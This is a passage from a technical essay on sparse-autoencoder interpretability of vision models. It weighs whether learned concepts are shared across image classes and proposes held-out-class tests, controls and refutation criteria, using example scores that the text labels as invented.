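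| Account | New images of a class, rebuilt with that class's dictionary | A class rebuilt with a dictionary from other classes | Effect of the jeeps' wheel vector in cabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Good | Good | Like the cabs' own wheel vector |
| Separate templates | Good | Little better than random | None |
| Image-specific mixtures | Little better than random | Little better than random | Unpredictable |
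| Regions or curves | Good with enough vectors | Good with enough vectors | Works only for similar wheels |
| Early sharing, late templates | Good | Good early, poor late | Works early, fails late |

The first two columns can't distinguish regions and curves from a shared vocabulary, because two classes can share a region just as they can share a direction.

### Concepts that curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) found curved concepts in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Its activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for ages, temperatures and colours also lie on smooth shapes. Gradually moving an activation from the typical point for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve.

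A sparse autoencoder can represent a loop by combining the same small group of vectors at every point, or it can "tile" the loop, with each vector covering a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found a messy mixture of the two. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), autoencoders reconstructing points on a circle could slightly lower their training loss by using more vectors, each active less often, so the objective rewards tiling, which splits one curved concept into many.

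Like absorption and fragmentation, tiling can hide reuse. If one vector covers wheels seen from the side and another wheels seen from the front, a difference in camera angle between jeep and cab photographs will look like a difference in concepts. Comparing jeeps and cabs photographed from the same angle would expose the mistake. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that tiling helps explain why repeated runs return different vectors, since many tilings describe the same curve equally well.

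*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B using regions, each with a centre and its own typical directions of variation. Steering the models with these regions often worked better than steering with a sparse autoencoder. This gives reason to doubt that single directions are the right unit, but it doesn't show whether different inputs share the regions.

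### Which concepts do different tasks use?

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops the region account for images in most detail. The team studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. It represents each image as 256 patches plus five extra tokens with no fixed place in the image. The team fitted 32,000 concepts to its activations on 1.4 million ImageNet images, with at most about eight active per token. They used the stable kind of autoencoder whose vectors are averages of real activations, which explained more than 88% of the variance.

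They then asked which concepts matter for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. For each task, a linear layer computes the answer from the activations, so they could calculate importance much as they would for the last layer of a classifier. They multiplied each concept's average coefficient by the inner product of its vector and the layer's weights.

The tasks used largely different concepts. Classification used the most concepts, probably in part because its outputs are the most varied. The 50 most important concepts for outlining objects all marked boundaries, such as those of animal ears, towers or sea urchin spines. For depth, the team removed particular cues from the pictures and found three families of concepts, which responded to converging lines, soft shadows and changes in texture.

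Fel and colleagues found that for rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three concepts most important for classification was active almost everywhere except on the animal. It vanished when they masked the animal, so it wasn't an ordinary background concept. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. An Elsewhere concept belongs to a shared vocabulary if it serves many classes, but is closer to a template if each class has its own.

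The differences between tasks don't count against a shared vocabulary, because tasks can use different parts of it. The boundary concepts are evidence for it, since an ear and a tower have little else in common. But they come from a network that never learned class labels, so a classifier might not have them.

### Sums of mixtures

Some findings fit poorly with the idea that concepts are a list of nearly independent directions. The concept vectors resembled one another more than random vectors would, and some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. Within an image, the patch activations formed a smooth, low-dimensional shape, even after the team removed information about position.

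Fel and colleagues therefore propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It assumes that a layer has a fixed set of landmark points, called archetypes, which fall into groups. Each activation uses a few of the groups. It takes a weighted average of the archetypes within each and adds the results:

x = Σ_g Σⱼ z_gⱼ a_gⱼ, with z_gⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ z_gⱼ = 1 for every active group g

Here a_gⱼ is archetype j of group g and z_gⱼ is its weight. (A Minkowski sum is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each of several regions.)

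Suppose an animal group contains rabbit (4, 0, 0) and cat (0, 4, 0), and a colour group contains brown (0, 0, 4) and white (0, 0, 2). A patch that is three-quarters rabbit, one-quarter cat and fully brown has the activation (3, 1, 4). Making it more rabbit-like also makes it less cat-like, and the animal part can't go past (4, 0, 0), whereas a direction has no end point. The hypothesis therefore predicts that moving an activation towards an archetype strengthens the concept up to a limit, while moving it further and further along a direction eventually produces activations the network never has.

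This hypothesis keeps the shared vocabulary but treats a concept as a point or a region instead of a direction. The archetypes belong to the layer, so both rabbits and sofas could use a "brown" archetype. The amount of a concept is its closeness to an archetype instead of a coefficient with no upper limit. If the hypothesis is right, it rules out a vocabulary of independent directions but not the reuse of concepts across classes.

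### Does the evidence show shared landmarks?

The main theoretical argument comes from the design of transformers. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the result is automatically a sum of mixtures, even in an untrained transformer. But the vectors come from the image being processed, so this mechanism alone gives each image its own landmarks, and something else has to make the same landmarks recur across images.

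The strongest experimental result has a similar gap. About ten archetypes per image were enough to rebuild the activations at least as well as the autoencoder did. But the team fitted these archetypes to each image separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all of ImageNet. One could test whether images share archetypes by rebuilding each image's activations with archetypes from another image.

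Fel and colleagues also found that a straight line between two activations quickly leaves the area where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close. Such a path would stay close for almost any shape of data, because it runs through real points. The straight-line result is awkward for the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits only if different activations use different groups, or if real activations fill a small part of the region.

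In the conference version of the paper, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a condition to the definition: coefficients should form blocks, because archetypes in the same group work together. After clustering, the archetypes' coefficients formed blocks but the autoencoder's did not, so this evidence depends on the method. Similar images also had similarly arranged patch activations, which is more relevant to reuse. This similarity counts against purely image-specific mixtures, but not against class templates.

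Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer can't generally identify the groups of archetypes. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of a triangle and its upside-down copy, but also of three line segments, so the same activations could come from two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues suggest that attention weights and earlier layers might distinguish such cases. They studied only one architecture and present their idea as a working hypothesis.

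### Leaving one class out

Class templates and shared concepts differ most clearly when a dictionary has to describe a class it has never seen. To test jeeps, set aside half of the jeep photographs and rebuild their activations with three dictionaries of equal size, allowing the same number of active concepts per patch. The scores here are invented:

| Dictionary | Fitted to | Variance explained |
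|---|---|---|
| Own | The other half of the jeep photographs | 0.80 |
| Others | Photographs of every class except jeeps | 0.72 |
| Random | Nothing | 0.30 |

The share of the possible gain that the other classes supply is

(others − random) / (own − random) = (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.84

or 84%. If jeeps had a template of their own with nothing in common with other classes, the share should be close to zero.

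The same solver should compute the coefficients for all three dictionaries, because an autoencoder's encoder may produce poor coefficients for jeeps even when its vectors could represent them well. Equal size also puts the "others" dictionary at a disadvantage, because its vectors have to cover hundreds of classes. A low share is therefore a reason to repeat the test with larger dictionaries. Dictionaries that are too large make the test uninformative, though, because even a random dictionary rebuilds everything perfectly if it has as many independent vectors as channels, coefficients of either sign and no cap on active concepts.

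The random baseline also needs a definition. Random directions are easy to beat. Activations picked at random from other classes would be a tougher baseline, because they already contain whatever is common to most pictures. If that baseline explained 0.60, the share for the same two dictionaries would be only 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%.

This version leaves jeeps out of the dictionary, but the network was still trained on them. A stricter test would use classes the network never saw. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020) provides 5,146 ImageNet categories outside the usual thousand, ranked by their similarity to those thousand and grouped into five levels. A network can't have learned a dedicated template for a class absent from its training, so a high share at the most distant level would be especially good evidence of reusable parts.

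### Published tests that come close

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, held out a whole dataset instead of a class. They fitted 16,384 concepts to the activations of DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, on ImageNet, then tested them on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled regions. The variance explained fell only from 0.83 on ImageNet to 0.79 on ADE20K. For a relative of NMF, it fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

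The dictionary worked well on new pictures, but the two collections contain many of the same things. To work out what share of the gain 0.79 represents, we would also need scores for a dictionary fitted to ADE20K and for a random one.

*Are visual dictionaries generalizable?* (2012) compared an image collection's own dictionary with one borrowed from another collection, using hand-designed image descriptors instead of network activations. A dictionary from Caltech-101, a collection of object pictures, worked as well for classifying 15 kinds of scene as the scenes' own dictionary did. Accuracy dropped somewhat when the scene dictionary was used to classify the object pictures, which the paper attributes to the scenes being less varied. A poor result in the held-out-class test may likewise mean that the remaining classes were too similar to one another to supply the necessary parts.

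*Learnable Visual Words for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) tested its model on two animals that were missing from training. The model matched a liger's face, hair and stripes to parts it had learned from lions and tigers. A liger is a cross between the two, so this is about the easiest case one could choose, and the paper gives examples rather than a score for this test.

Zhu and Luo left out a network, CLIP, rather than a class. Adding a private dictionary for CLIP raised the variance explained from about 0.5 to 0.83. Much of what the shared dictionary missed was therefore recoverable, but only with vectors fitted to CLIP.

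### Why good reconstruction and good pictures can't decide

A dictionary can rebuild a class's activations well whether the network uses shared parts or a few templates for different views of a jeep. Even when the class is held out, the 0.08 gap between the "others" dictionary and the jeeps' own could include the feature the network uses to tell jeeps from cabs, just as CRAFT's reconstructions lost information that the classifier needed. Running the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations would show whether it still classifies them as jeeps.

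Better reconstruction doesn't reliably give better concepts. Beattie and colleagues also tried a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries together, with an average of only 6.5 active concepts per patch. It explained 0.30 of the variance on ADE20K, against 0.79 for the standard autoencoder, yet it had a reasonably well-matched concept for 41% of the labelled classes, against the standard autoencoder's 26%. Mencattini and colleagues note that, at a fixed limit on active concepts, the dictionary with the best reconstruction can have vectors that mix unrelated things.

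Attractive example images show that we can interpret a concept where it is strongest, but not that the network uses it. For example, an Elsewhere concept might look like "grass" around a rabbit even though it depends on the rabbit.

Scores meant to replace human judgement don't settle the matter. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model read captions of image patches, guess what a concept responds to and predict its activity on other images. They checked this method in a user study. Common measures of autoencoder quality correlated neither with the method's results nor with one another. Two people who choose a dictionary using different measures could therefore end up with different sets of concepts.

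### Controls for the held-out-class test

The test should also be run on an untrained network of the same design. If the share were 84% there too, the score would not be measuring learned concepts.

Repeating the fit with several random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. If the vectors differ from run to run but the share always stays between 80% and 86%, the different sets of vectors probably describe the same reusable information.

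Similar-looking classes need a separate test, because a dictionary trained without jeeps can still learn a lot about them from cabs and pickups. The test is to leave out all vehicles and compare the result with leaving out jeeps alone. Suppose the variance explained falls from 0.72 to 0.50. The share then drops from 84% to 40%, so more than half of the apparent sharing came from similar classes.

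The last control removes one class's vector from another class's activations, as in the wheel removals described earlier, and compares the effect with that of a random vector that removes an equally large part of the activation. In an invented example, the "cab" score falls by 3.4 when we remove the jeeps' wheel vector, by 4.0 when we remove the cabs' own wheel vector, and by 0.4 when we remove the random vector. After we subtract the random vector's effect from both, the jeeps' vector has (3.4 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4), or 83%, of the effect of the cabs' own. If removing the cabs' own vector has no effect, we can't tell from this test whether the classes share a wheel concept, and a different pair of classes would be more useful.

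A transfer can fail even when two classes share a concept. If the wheel concept is curved, a change that suits a jeep's wheel may push a cab's activation off the curve. Before concluding that the classes have separate wheel concepts, one should try moving the cab's activation between typical wheel points.

### Which failures would refute the claim?

The claim is that the network has one set of concepts with the same meaning and role across inputs and classes. Some negative results would refute it, others would narrow its scope, and many would only show that a method is unsuitable.

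| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Other classes do no better than random for most held-out classes, although own dictionaries do well, and interventions don't transfer | Refutes the claim and favours class templates |
| Even a class's own dictionary does no better than random on new images of the class, whatever the method | Refutes the claim and favours image-specific mixtures |
| Sharing disappears when related classes are absent | Narrows it to families of classes |
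| Sharing disappears in late layers | Narrows it to early layers |
| The same vector is active in two classes but has different effects | Narrows it to shared meaning without a shared role |
| Regions or groups of vectors transfer, but single vectors don't | Changes the form of the vocabulary |
| Vectors change with the seed, but the held-out scores and effects don't | Counts against reading single vectors as the network's own units |
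| A larger dictionary splits "wheel" by viewing angle | Counts against that dictionary's level of detail |
| An untrained network scores as well | Counts against the score as a measure of learned reuse |

The first two results refute the claim only if they hold for several methods, dictionary sizes and layers. A single dictionary might fail because it has too few vectors or is built on the wrong assumption about the shape of a concept.

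A concept's absence from a class counts against a shared set of concepts only if the class contains what the concept represents, so a fair test of "wheel" needs classes with wheels. Lim and colleagues looked for a hockey-and-skates concept in other datasets. It was weak in pictures of flowers and pets, where its top images made no sense. It was stronger in a collection of food pictures, where one of its top images had a hockey game in the background.

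A defender of the claim could explain away each failed test by proposing a more flexible kind of region, until any result would fit. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the form of a concept, the maximum dictionary size and the passing score before they run the test. For example, they might count a share below 20% for most classes in the middle layers, together with failed interventions, as a refutation. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it after seeing the scores would be worse.
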